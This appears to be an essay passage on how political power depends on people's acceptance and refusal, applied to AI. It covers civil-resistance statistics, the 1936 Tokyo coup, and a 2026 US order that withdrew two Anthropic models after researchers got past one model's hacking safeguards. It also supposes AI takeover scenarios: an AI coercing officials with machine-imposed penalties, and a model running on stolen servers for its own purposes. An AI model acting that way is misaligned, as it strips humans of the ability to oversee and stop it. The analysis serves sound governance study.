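An AI could produce this kind of fear without human enforcers. If its machines could impose a penalty of 2 on every official who refused, whatever the other officials did, an official who refused would get −2 instead of 0 in the obedience game. Officials would then do better to obey whenever they thought there was more than a 1 in 4 chance that enough others would obey.

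If fear can create acceptance, force can be a cause of status rather than an alternative to it. But status still reaches further, because people use an accepted registry to settle sales that the AI doesn't know about. Cheap surveillance narrows this difference, since an AI that watched every sale could make people who rejected its registry behave almost exactly like people who accepted it. The two groups would still behave differently if the surveillance failed, and a foreign bank beyond the AI's reach could ignore the registry even while the surveillance worked.

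### Withdrawing acceptance together

People who want to stop obeying also face the obedience game, so they too need a signal that everyone can see. On 21 December 1989 a crowd in Bucharest booed the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu during a speech on live television. Millions of Romanians already disliked him, but now they could all see that others dared to show it. He fled by helicopter the next day.

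Hume and Sharp argued that rulers depend on such people, but they had no statistics on how often refusal works. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected some for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They listed 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede, and classified each as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its goal within about a year of its peak and clearly contributed to the result. 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

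Chenoweth and Stephan explain the difference mainly by participation. More people can join a boycott than a guerrilla band, and a large, varied crowd is more likely to include relatives and neighbours of the soldiers facing it, who may refuse to shoot. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. This became known as the "3.5% rule". Chenoweth has since identified two exceptions, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain after 2011, and treats the figure as a rule of thumb.

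Critics have questioned how Chenoweth and Stephan classified the campaigns. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out in 2018 that many supposedly nonviolent movements included riots, and found that such unarmed violence often accompanied moves towards democracy. In 2020, Alexei Anisin added campaigns missing from the data, put unarmed violence in a separate category, and found a much smaller advantage for nonviolence. Selection is also a problem, because people may choose peaceful methods where a government is already weak, and historians are more likely to overlook a small, failed nonviolent campaign than a small war. Success has also become rarer. By Chenoweth's count, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and about 8% of violent ones succeeded in the decade after 2010.

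The results support the idea that broad refusal can bring down a ruler who has soldiers. They provide very little evidence about a ruler who uses machines as enforcers, because every government in the data relied on humans. An AI that needed only several thousand grid engineers and technicians might survive a march by 3.5% of the US population, about 12 million people, but lose control if those workers stayed at home.

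### Withdrawal by a single act

Sometimes one person can stop a seizure of power that would otherwise take a crowd to stop. In February 1936 junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo and killed several political and military leaders. According to Orbach, senior generals were divided at first, and the coup's supporters were in the better position. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if the army did not. After that no general could openly support the rebels, and the revolt was over within days.

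Officials do this routinely on a smaller scale. A registrar can strike off a company through which an AI owns its property, a court can order it to give up a building, and a bank can freeze its account, as Tether froze the wallets of a fraud ring. One such act is enough because the people who have to respond have already agreed whose decision to follow and don't need to coordinate again. The act fails if they stop following that official, or if the AI's machines control the building and nobody can enforce the court's order.

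### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The American government used authority of this kind on two AI models in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners who defend computer systems. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then got past some of those safeguards and got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one.

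At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) says in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it did so within hours. The department had threatened to prosecute the company, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

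The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and said other public models could find them too. Anthropic said it would comply with the order but disagreed with it.

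The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. The department had long told companies that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user receives only the model's answers, not its weights (the numbers that make up the model). A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require a review (S&P Global, 2026).

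Without waiting for a court to rule, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time, and promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. On 26 June the department let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and access returned the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

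The order affected other developers too. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) that the threat of similar treatment has made a supposedly voluntary review compulsory in practice, although an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any licensing requirement. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, Conner notes that the government had still not released its framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

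The letter made the models unavailable without anyone entering a data centre, and the weights stayed on working servers. It was effective because Anthropic's managers treated it as binding, even though they thought it mistaken and lawyers doubted its validity. The models' abilities made no difference, since the company controlled the machines they ran on. If a copy of Mythos had been running on stolen servers for its own purposes, the department would have had no company to write to, and would have had to find the machines or cut off their power.
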